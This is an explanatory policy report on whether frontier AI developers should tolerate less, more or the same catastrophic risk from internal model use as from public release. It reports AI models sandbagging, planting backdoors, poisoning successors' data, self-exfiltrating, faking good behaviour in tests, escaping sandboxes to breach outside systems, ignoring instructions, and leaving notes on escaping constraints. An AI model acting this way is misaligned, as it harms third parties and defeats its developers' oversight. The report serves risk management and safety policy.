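# How much risk to accept from AI models used inside a company, compared with public release

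## What internal use, public release and tolerated risk mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff usually use a new model internally for weeks or months before its public release, testing it, writing code with it and using it to help build its successor. The company may never release it. This report is about how much risk of catastrophe, meaning mass death or comparable harm, a developer should accept during internal use compared with public release.

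*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that policymakers were already working on models offered to outsiders but had a "serious blind spot" about models used inside companies. This gap has since become a practical matter. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Her sources, more than two dozen, are unnamed, so it is hard to tell how widely staff share this view. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than its best-known system and that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release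 stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Holding a model back looks like the cautious choice. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills otherwise: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### From the sandbox to general availability

Internal use is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems. Stix and colleagues point out that other AI systems may use an internal model, and could even be its only users. Internal use covers unreleased models, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes in-house versions of released models that have extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Public release means making a model available to people and organisations outside the developer, whether to all of them or to selected customers.

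OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company tries to contain the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with few permissions. Once staff begin to use the model, the emphasis shifts to testing and close monitoring for misalignment, where a model pursues aims or uses means its developer did not intend. After release, the company must also guard at scale against misuse, where people deliberately use the model to cause harm.

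A company can also give a model only to selected customers, which is a step between staff use and general availability. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic does not plan to sell the model generally, because it can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself and wide access would speed up attacks.

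The number of users grows from training to internal use to public release, but the model's access to the developer's own systems is greatest during internal use. OpenAI's training environments have no live internet connection, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the same policy statement by the Chinese technology site IT之家. In internal use, staff can connect the model to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and the company accepts that this raises the risk. Outside customers can connect a model to their own systems but not to OpenAI's.

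Each stage describes the access the developer intends the model to have, which may differ from the access it has. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026 a model still in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the sandbox's network settings, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition, as it appears in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company therefore does not deploy an unreleased model by letting an outside laboratory test it, though on a plain reading it does by letting a partner company use the model to work on the partner's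 own software.

### What differs between the settings

A developer can vet its staff and limit who among them may use a model. Stix and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the whole company, possibly including contractors; chosen teams; and a handful of leaders. Narrower access leaves fewer people able to misuse the model, but also fewer able to notice misuse. Exposure, the opportunity for harm that a setting offers, can still be large inside a company when measured by model runs instead of users. Anthropic ran 133 million contractor exchanges with its bioweapon filters off over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That figure counts exchanges, not people, and is not evidence that anyone asked for anything dangerous.

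**Privileged access** is the ability of a model or an employee to read or change code, training data, computing resources, security systems or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read such things from permission to write new ones and permission to execute, which means putting a change into effect without waiting for a person. A model that reviews a company's code may read the code of the system that monitors it. With permission to execute, it could change that system. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could only describe much of this as plausible, because they found no public evidence of what internal models could access. OpenAI has since confirmed part of it in an account of its staff's practice.

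Developers train released models to decline harmful requests, but their researchers also keep "helpful-only" versions for internal use, which comply with everything. Delaney and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Refusals would have hidden the ability being tested. In the wrong hands, that same version is more dangerous than any model on sale. Stix and colleagues add that safety work on a released model improves the product and protects the company's reputation, but these incentives are weaker for a model that no customer sees.

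Outside testers, auditors and curious members of the public can examine a model once it is released, but they may never see one that is used only inside the company. This has begun to change. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. Apollo, for example, may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, so the scrutiny depends partly on OpenAI's cooperation.

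OpenAI's engineering suggests that an internal model is not necessarily easier to switch off than a public one. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the company built the system for research jobs, which are scattered and change often. Its service for outside customers is more centralised and already had ways to take a model down. The 35 seconds exclude the time it takes a person or monitoring system to notice a problem. In either setting, a developer cannot withdraw a copy of the weights that has left its control, or an answer that a user has already put to use.

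Public release spreads a model's benefits among customers, while the benefits of internal use go first to the developer, especially when the model speeds up AI research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow reluctant to release such models for fear of helping competitors. Some benefits of internal use still reach outsiders. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, and safety testing, which is a form of internal use, protects later users. But a catastrophe that began inside a company would mostly harm people who had never used the model and may not have known it existed.

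### Tolerance, estimate, threshold and safety case

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a specified harm occurring over a specified period that a decision-maker will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold and argues that companies should set it before assessing the risk, since a company that waits for the results has a strong incentive to find them acceptable.

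A risk estimate is the probability of that harm judged to remain after safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as access limits, monitoring, isolation or refusal training. The decision-maker compares the estimate with the tolerance and, if the estimate is higher, adds safeguards or does not proceed. Estimates are often given in words. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", Axios reported. That change does not show how much risk the company would accept.

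A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for further safeguards. One example is the ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Because abilities are easier to measure than risks, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use a risk tolerance to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the thresholds. But risk also depends on how many people can use the model and what they want from it, so the same model can pose quite different risks before and after release.

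A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated use is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to Raj, the company nonetheless required an approved safety case by November for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

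Risk can be described as absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is the total probability of a harm, and marginal risk is how much a decision raises that probability. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. That figure is marginal, so it doesn't show how likely such an acquisition already was.

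### How bad a catastrophe

A tolerated probability means little until someone says what it is a probability of. California's legislature wrote down one answer. In SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

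- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information a model outputs if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than such a model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

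The definition includes "use" as well as "deployment", so it covers models that never leave the company. It sets a threshold for severity but not for probability, and "foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Its severity threshold is lower than some others in use, which start at thousands of deaths. Because these thresholds differ, two companies that both quote "1 in 10,000" for a catastrophe may have accepted very different risks. Someone who would tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 60 people might find the same chance of a pandemic that kills 60 million intolerable.

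### Three meanings of "stricter"

People who say the limit on internal use should be stricter may want the developer to tolerate a lower probability of harm, to provide more evidence that the risk is below whatever probability it tolerates, or to use heavier safeguards. A developer can do any one of these without the other two. People arguing about internal use misunderstand each other when one side means the probability and the other means the safeguards.

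Take a developer that tolerates the same yearly probability of a catastrophe in both settings. The figures are invented.

| | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated probability per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Estimate without safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Reduction needed | tenfold | hundredfold |
| Safeguards that do most of the work | isolation, limits on what the model may change, monitoring of its actions | refusal training, filters, monitoring of accounts |

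Before safeguards, the public version poses the higher risk because a few of its very many users will try to build a weapon. The internal version has few users but can alter the developer's own systems. The two need different safeguards, since refusal training would do little to stop a model that sabotages code on its own initiative, and a customer with a recipe for a weapon would hardly be hindered by isolating the developer's servers. The company is not being laxer with itself than with the public when it lets staff work with a model that refuses nothing. Koessler and colleagues describe the freedom to choose safeguards as a feature of the simplest kind of risk threshold, under which a company may use any safety measures that bring the risk below the limit before it proceeds.

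Suppose the safeguards work and both estimates fall to 1 in 20,000. The public estimate is based on outside testing and long experience with similar releases. The internal estimate is based on only three weeks of monitoring logs, and the true risk could easily be ten times higher, at 1 in 2,000, which is well over the limit. The developer may reasonably approve the release and delay internal use until it knows more. It would then be requiring stronger evidence for internal use, even though it tolerates the same risk in both cases and the internal safeguards had less risk to remove.

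With severity, period and kind of risk held fixed, the remaining question is whether the tolerated probability of catastrophe (the first row) should be lower for internal use than for public release, higher, or the same.

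## List the ways each setting could lead to catastrophe

A comparison of internal use and public release has to start with a list of what can go wrong in each. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, but counts only the risk that customers will use its model to build weapons. It could believe for years that it was within that limit while its internal model covertly sabotaged the company's safety research.

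### Means, motive and opportunity

In their guide to reporting the risks of internal use, written for companies, Delaney and colleagues first distinguish between harm a model does on its own initiative, which they call autonomous AI misbehaviour, and harm an employee or contractor does, which they call an insider threat. Either one needs means (the ability to cause the harm, and usually to hide it), motive (an inclination to cause it) and opportunity (a chance to do it without anyone stepping in). If any one of these is missing, deliberate harm should not occur.

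A model's means of causing a catastrophe are its skill at research, software and hacking, and any ability to act or reason in ways its monitors miss. Its motive is whatever aims or habits it learned in training. Its opportunity comes from the permissions staff give it and the gaps in their monitoring. For an insider who misuses the model, the means are whatever it lets them do beyond what publicly available tools allow. Their motive might be money or pressure from a foreign government, and their opportunity depends on who can access which systems and whether anyone reads the logs.

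The same headings of motive, opportunity and means apply to public release. Some of the millions of customers will have a motive to cause harm, and an account gives them an opportunity, so refusal training and filters mostly work by withholding the means. A developer that lets its researchers use a helpful-only model has given them the means, so it relies on vetting and access limits.

Delaney and colleagues expect safety arguments based on a lack of means to fail first, since each new model is more capable than the last. Arguments based on opportunity are strongest when someone regularly tries to defeat the controls. In the long run, they think, companies will rely mainly on arguments about motive, which is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour in tests. An entry in the inventory that is harmless for this year's model may be dangerous with the next, so a developer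 has to redo the inventory for each more capable model.

A model can acquire a bad motive that nobody intended to give it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 of the company's real training environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked systems inside and outside the company, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The researchers chose flawed environments on purpose, so the result shows that careless training can produce such a motive, not that any model in use has one.

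### Eight pathways for a misaligned model

Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause or prepare a catastrophe in its August 2026 Risk Report. It had published essentially the same list in February, according to the news site SOFX.

Four of the ways a model could lead to catastrophe involve research on AI itself. A model could hold back effort across safety research in general, which developers call sandbagging, making all of that work a little worse. It could undermine one particular project, such as a test meant to catch deception. It could leave a backdoor in the company's code for a later misaligned model to use, or poison the data on which the company trains that later model. These risks arise mainly in internal use, because the model needs access to the developer's own research, code and training data. A released model could also sandbag when an outside safety laboratory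 relies on it, but that laboratory does not train the developer's next model.

Two more paths to catastrophe involve a model escaping control. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its weights to computers outside the company and runs there by itself. In a rogue internal deployment, it keeps running on the developer's machines without the developer knowing. Both risks arise mainly from internal use. A model working for a customer usually runs on the developer's servers, and it can't reach its weights directly through the customer's systems. If a developer publishes the weights, self-exfiltration is no longer a separate danger, since anyone can already run a copy.

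The remaining two pathways are sabotage of research at another well-resourced AI developer and manipulation of decisions in a major government. Both require the developer or government to be using the model, so they arise mainly after release, including release to a few selected customers.

Six of the eight pathways therefore fall mainly under internal use. This count doesn't reflect how likely each one is, and one likely pathway can pose more risk than six unlikely ones. The list also covers only misalignment, so a full inventory would need to add the ways people could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

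### People who misuse or steal a model

An insider could use an internal model to develop a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack. The insider could also tamper with the training of the model's successor or steal the model's weights. Delaney and colleagues argue that a strong internal model makes the old problem of the disloyal employee worse, because it gives that person a powerful tool and is itself worth stealing. Anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals and use it without the developer's safeguards.

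Their guide leaves out theft by hackers without inside help because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one. That comparison seems right, but it is a reason to list theft under both settings. They also expect unreleased models to become more attractive targets if the gap between internal and public abilities widens.

After release, the people who might misuse a model are customers and anyone who gains access to a customer's account. A threat intelligence report published in September (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases of outsiders abusing the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's analysts consider AI's help at every stage of an attack a more pronounced risk than models finding new software flaws in bulk, which commentators often worry about. This help lets attackers work faster and against more targets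 with fewer resources. The cases confirm that some users of a released model have a motive to misuse it, but they are not evidence of how many would attempt mass killing.

A model could also cause a catastrophe by honest mistake. Delaney and colleagues exclude failures of ability, such as faulty code from a model whose task was too hard for it. Faulty code is usually a nuisance, but a model in charge of a dangerous industrial process could kill people by making an error. That can happen at the developer or at a customer, and whoever sets a tolerance for catastrophe should state whether it includes such accidents.

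### Direct and indirect harm

People usually picture direct catastrophes, in which somebody uses a model to make a pathogen and releases it, or a model attacks a power grid, and people die. A model or an insider can also cause harm indirectly, by changing something that leads to deaths later. For example, if a model corrupts a safety test, the company may then release a successor with a fault that the test would have caught.

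Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes undramatic ways that internal use could lead to catastrophe. A model that writes and runs research code could alter a few numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards dead ends. Such small acts are hard to catch in research, where no one knows the right answer beforehand. Even without malice, a model trying too hard to complete its instructions might weaken oversight because oversight gets in the way. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

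Indirect harm is hard to assign under a yearly risk limit. Suppose an internal model sabotages a safety test of its successor in 2027, and the successor passes, is released, and causes a catastrophe in 2029. The deaths come from a public model, but the internal use of its predecessor made them possible. It seems most sensible to count the risk against internal use in the year of the sabotage. Otherwise a developer could do its most dangerous work in private and have all the resulting harm counted against the release of another model.

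### Research that outruns oversight

Internal models can cause harm indirectly, even without misconduct by anyone. Developers use them to speed up AI research, and if abilities grow faster than people can test models and build safeguards, a company may end up running a system it does not understand. Delaney and colleagues warn that the pace of automated research could strain human oversight. This danger does not fit easily into their scheme of misbehaving models and disloyal insiders, because the staff and the model may all be doing what the company asked.

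METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded, in passages Zvi quotes, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that using AI in research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

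The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in this because its view changed several times during the study.

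The figure of two is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

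Readers cannot check most of this themselves. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so make the danger worse. He may be right, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement.

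The speed-up is also harder to see from outside because it is clearest in models that Anthropic has not released. The company had published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had already exceeded two. METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

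A doubling in the rate of progress is dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare for new abilities. If a gain in ability that used to take a year now takes six months, a safety team that needs nine months to prepare for it will finish three months late instead of three months early. This can happen well before AI does all of the research, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking. METR does not treat the doubling itself as a catastrophe, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low.

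Anthropic has already seen some of its oversight fall behind. By the spring of 2026, it was producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people could not review the flagged environments quickly enough. After freezing changes for about a month, it flagged problems in over 10% of the environments then in use. Anthropic does not attribute the backlog to AI, so this example shows only that human checking can fall behind when work speeds up.

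### Whether harm stays inside the company

It is tempting to assume that a model no outsider can use will not hurt outsiders. Events in 2026 contradict this.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. The models included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The test measured their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Transformer reports that Hugging Face held the answers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to an aircraft on a test flight crashing into people on the ground.

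The same week, OpenAI reported that another unreleased model had posted benchmark results on the public internet, ignoring an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff and later restored it with better safeguards. The public learned of the episode at least ten weeks after it happened.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The test environment, run by an outside evaluator, was supposed to be closed, but somebody had left it connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government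 body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident of its own, from January, which its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed. An internal incident can evidently go unnoticed for months, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

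None of these events was a catastrophe. Most arose in tests of hacking ability, for which the developer had removed safeguards, not in ordinary use by staff. Anthropic points out that such tests reward persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The rate of incidents in these tests is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a model that helps engineers write code. But a model used by staff may routinely have access to the internet and internal systems, so it would have fewer restrictions to escape.

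The incidents disprove the general assumption that harm stays inside the company. None of Anthropic's eight pathways closely describes the Hugging Face breach, in which the models attacked a third party while pursuing a task, so this kind of attack needs its own entry. It makes sense to count these incidents under internal use, even where the tests ran on an outsider's computers, because the evaluators were testing the models and not using them as customers. A released model acting as a customer's agent could do the same thing, so the entry belongs under both settings.

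### Whether the users are few and trusted

Whether an internal model has only a small number of vetted users depends on who counts as internal. Developers pay large numbers of contractors to converse with models and rate the replies, then use this data in training.

Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges without its biological-weapons filters between May 2025, when the company began releasing models with those filters, and April 2026. The Next Web, citing the August Risk Report, puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000, or about 2,700 exchanges each. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but according to the Risk Report, many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even would-be weapon makers who seek known agents, a less demanding class than those who seek new ones. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Anthropic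 had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The more people who can use a model, the more likely it is that at least one of them wants to use it for mass killing. If each person independently has a probability *p* of wanting to do so, the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one such person is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, an invented figure, the chance is about 0.5% for 500 employees and about 39% for 50,000 contractors. Good vetting lowers *p*, but here the largest group had the weakest vetting.

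The missing filters did not lead to a catastrophe. Wanting to build a weapon is far from being able to build one, and the model was also trained to refuse, so it would not necessarily have answered everything without the filters. Unlike the hacking incidents, though, this failure arose in routine work and lasted eleven months. On a platform this large, internal use is exposed to nearly as much misuse as public release, but without the filters that protected the released product.

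### The pathways by setting

The table lists each pathway under the setting where it mainly arises. Anyone setting a risk tolerance can go through the rows and state whether their figure includes each harm.

| Pathway | Where it mainly arises | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model holds back effort across safety research | Internal use | Indirect |
| Model undermines a particular safety project | Internal use | Indirect |
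| Model leaves backdoors in code for later models | Internal use | Indirect |
| Model poisons the training data of its successors | Internal use | Indirect |
| Model copies its weights out and runs uncontrolled | Internal use | Direct or indirect |
| Model runs unnoticed on the developer's machines | Internal use | Direct or indirect |
| Model sabotages research at another AI developer | After release | Indirect |
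| Model manipulates decisions in a major government | After release | Direct or indirect |
| Model attacks outside systems while pursuing a task | Both | Direct |
| Model makes a lethal mistake in a task beyond its ability | Both | Direct |
| Employee or contractor uses a model to build a weapon or attack systems | Internal use | Direct |
| Employee or contractor tampers with a model or its training | Internal use | Indirect |
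| Insider or hacker steals the weights | Both | Direct or indirect |
| Customer uses a model to build a weapon or attack systems | After release | Direct |
| AI research advances faster than people can oversee it | Internal use | Indirect |

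## Decide whether the internal limit should be stricter or looser

An AI model can kill people who have never dealt with its developer, whether it is used inside the company or released publicly. Writers on internal use mostly argue about how likely such deaths are, and rarely about what likelihood a developer should accept. Their arguments can still support a looser internal limit, a stricter one, or the same limit in both settings.

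### The case for a looser limit

Companies have adopted looser internal limits more through practice than by arguing for them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that many developers' safety policies centre on tests before public release. This makes sense for cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a company that tests a model only before release has in effect accepted whatever risk the model posed before then. Transformer illustrates the intuition behind a looser internal limit with General Motors employees driving souped-up trucks in a locked arena, where they might hurt themselves but nobody outside.

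The case for a looser internal limit has real strengths. A developer can choose its staff, watch what they do with a model and cut off their access. It may also have to use a model to find out whether it is safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which had posted its benchmark results online. The company's existing tests had missed some new kinds of failure, so it built new tests from those failures and improved the training and monitoring before letting staff use the model again. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This shows that the controls work on failures OpenAI already knew about, but not that they would catch new ones.

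Critics doubt that the users are as few or as well vetted as this case assumes. Anthropic's 50,000 contractors are one reason. Another is that Anthropic decided one of its security standards no longer needed to withstand weight theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this change in May 2025. Anthropic called it minor, but Greenblatt was not so sure, because outsiders did not know what fraction of employees had such access. Defenders of the looser limit can rightly reply that a company could give access to fewer people and screen them better, but the safety would then come from those measures rather than from the model being internal.

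A similar objection applies to monitoring. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The defender can reply that a company learns to fix such vulnerabilities by finding them.

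The need to learn from use is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't require a looser limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and a year of company-wide use would carry a chance of 1 in 1,000. A two-week trial with a tenth of that use would carry a chance of about 1 in 260,000, well within the limit, assuming risk rises in proportion to use. That assumption fails for a model that waits for one good opportunity to cause harm, but a short trial might not reveal much about such a model anyway.

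*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures notes blog, accepts that internal use may help a company assess a model's alignment, but its author would prefer companies to try models first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. METR wants companies, at a minimum, to test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely internally.

The most ambitious argument for internal use is that people will need strong AI to protect them from stronger AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes handing AI systems virtually all the work of managing AI risk, including building safer successors, as one of the main strategies. To pursue that strategy, a developer has to use powerful models itself. But it only works if those models are not secretly working against their developer, which is one of the risks an internal limit is meant to cover.

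### The case for a stricter limit

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that internal AI development accounts for most of the early risk from scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims of its own. A model that does AI research needs computing power and access to model weights, and it could use them to run unmonitored copies of itself. In most other jobs, a developer can remove the permissions that would let a model do this kind of damage. Companies would also find it very expensive to stop using AI for AI development.

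His claim covers a period when models are just powerful enough to be extremely useful and dangerous, developers make a reasonable effort at prevention, and safety techniques have not fundamentally improved. He expects some of his specific arguments to be wrong. He finds it plausible that controlling these models will be quite easy, because a developer can also remove many of their permissions. So internal use could account for most of the risk even if that risk is not high.

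Models in internal use may also have weaker restrictions. The need to measure dangerous abilities justifies giving helpful-only versions to the researchers who run those tests, but not to everyone else in the company.

Few outsiders can check how a company uses its models internally, but companies can choose to give them more access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Charnock and colleagues report that British and American government testers received non-public versions of the two companies' safeguards and found weaknesses, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

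*Beware delaying public deployment* describes a loop in which a company uses a model internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new model. If the new model is willing and able to seize control, it does so. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to build the next one. The catastrophe happens after a release, but on this view a company that saves its strictest check for release applies it too late, because the model's aims were settled earlier, when its predecessor did the research.

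One objection is that a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after release. The post accepts this but argues that people probably couldn't keep such a model from reaching the public. The model might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, or escape, or competitors might push the company to release it. These predictions concern models that are superhuman in many fields and rest largely on the author's judgement. They give a reason to take internal research seriously before such models exist, but they don't establish how likely a takeover is.

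METR adds that companies developing models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. It proposes earlier testing, better security, monitoring, disclosure and whistleblower protection. These would make the rules for internal use stricter by demanding more evidence and heavier safeguards, but they wouldn't lower the probability of harm that companies may accept.

OpenAI has accepted part of the case, writing that as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). This claim, too, is about the size of the risk, and a company could agree with it without changing how much risk it accepts.

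### The case for one limit

If deaths matter equally whether an employee or a customer made the pathogen that caused them, the tolerated probability of a pandemic should depend on how many people would die, not on where the model was running. The company would then choose whatever safeguards each setting needs. California's SB 53 is somewhat similar in that it calls for developers to review their safeguards when they decide to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally" (quoted in Delaney et al.). However, the law gives no tolerated probability, so it supports reviewing both decisions but not any particular limit.

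"One limit" could mean that internal use and public release each get the same limit, or that they share a single total. If a company allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each, its combined risk can be nearly 1 in 5,000. Someone who thinks all deaths count equally should care about the combined risk.

A shared limit on total risk also lets a company add safeguards where they reduce risk the most. Suppose the yearly risk is 4 in 100,000 from internal use and 6 in 100,000 from public release, and the company can afford one more safeguard. An internal safeguard would cut the internal risk to 3 in 100,000, for a total of 9, while a public one would cut the public risk to 2, for a total of 6. A separate internal limit of 3 in 100,000 would force the company to choose the internal safeguard, even though it leaves the total risk higher.

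Supporters of a stricter internal limit can reply that only the company knows enough to calculate this total. If the company underestimates the internal share, it could appear to have room for more risk when it has none. A separate limit would at least make it state an internal figure that others can challenge. This is a good reason to report internal and public risk separately, but not a reason to tolerate less internal risk.

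### Counting the same fact twice

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation setting its criteria for acceptable risk before it estimates the risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI companies. Under this approach, a fact that makes catastrophe less likely should lower the risk estimate, but not also raise the amount of risk the organisation will accept.

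Suppose a developer tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 after release. It has few internal users and monitors them closely, so it estimates the internal risk at 1 in 100,000. That is well within the limit, so it could already drop some other safeguards. If it also raises the internal limit to 1 in 1,000 because it has few users, it can drop far more of them. The public could then face ten times as much risk from internal use as the developer would accept from a release.

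People who want a stricter limit can also count the same factors twice, by using privileged access and missing refusals as reasons to lower the tolerance. Those factors already raise the risk estimate, and the developer has to bring it back down with other safeguards.

Lack of scrutiny is different because it makes the estimate less certain. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its yearly internal risk is 1 in 20,000, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 2,000. The average is about 1 in 10,500, so the doubt has nearly doubled the estimate and left it only just within a limit of 1 in 10,000. Instead of using the average, the developer could keep its central estimate of 1 in 20,000 and require a wide safety margin. If it both uses the average and requires a wide margin, it should recognise that it is counting the doubt twice.

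| Argument | Position it is meant to support | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Users are few and vetted | Looser | Estimate |
| The developer monitors use closely | Looser | Estimate |
| The developer can withdraw access quickly | Looser | Estimate |
| Use teaches the developer about the model | Looser | Evidence for the estimate, and benefit |
| The model has privileged access | Stricter | Estimate |
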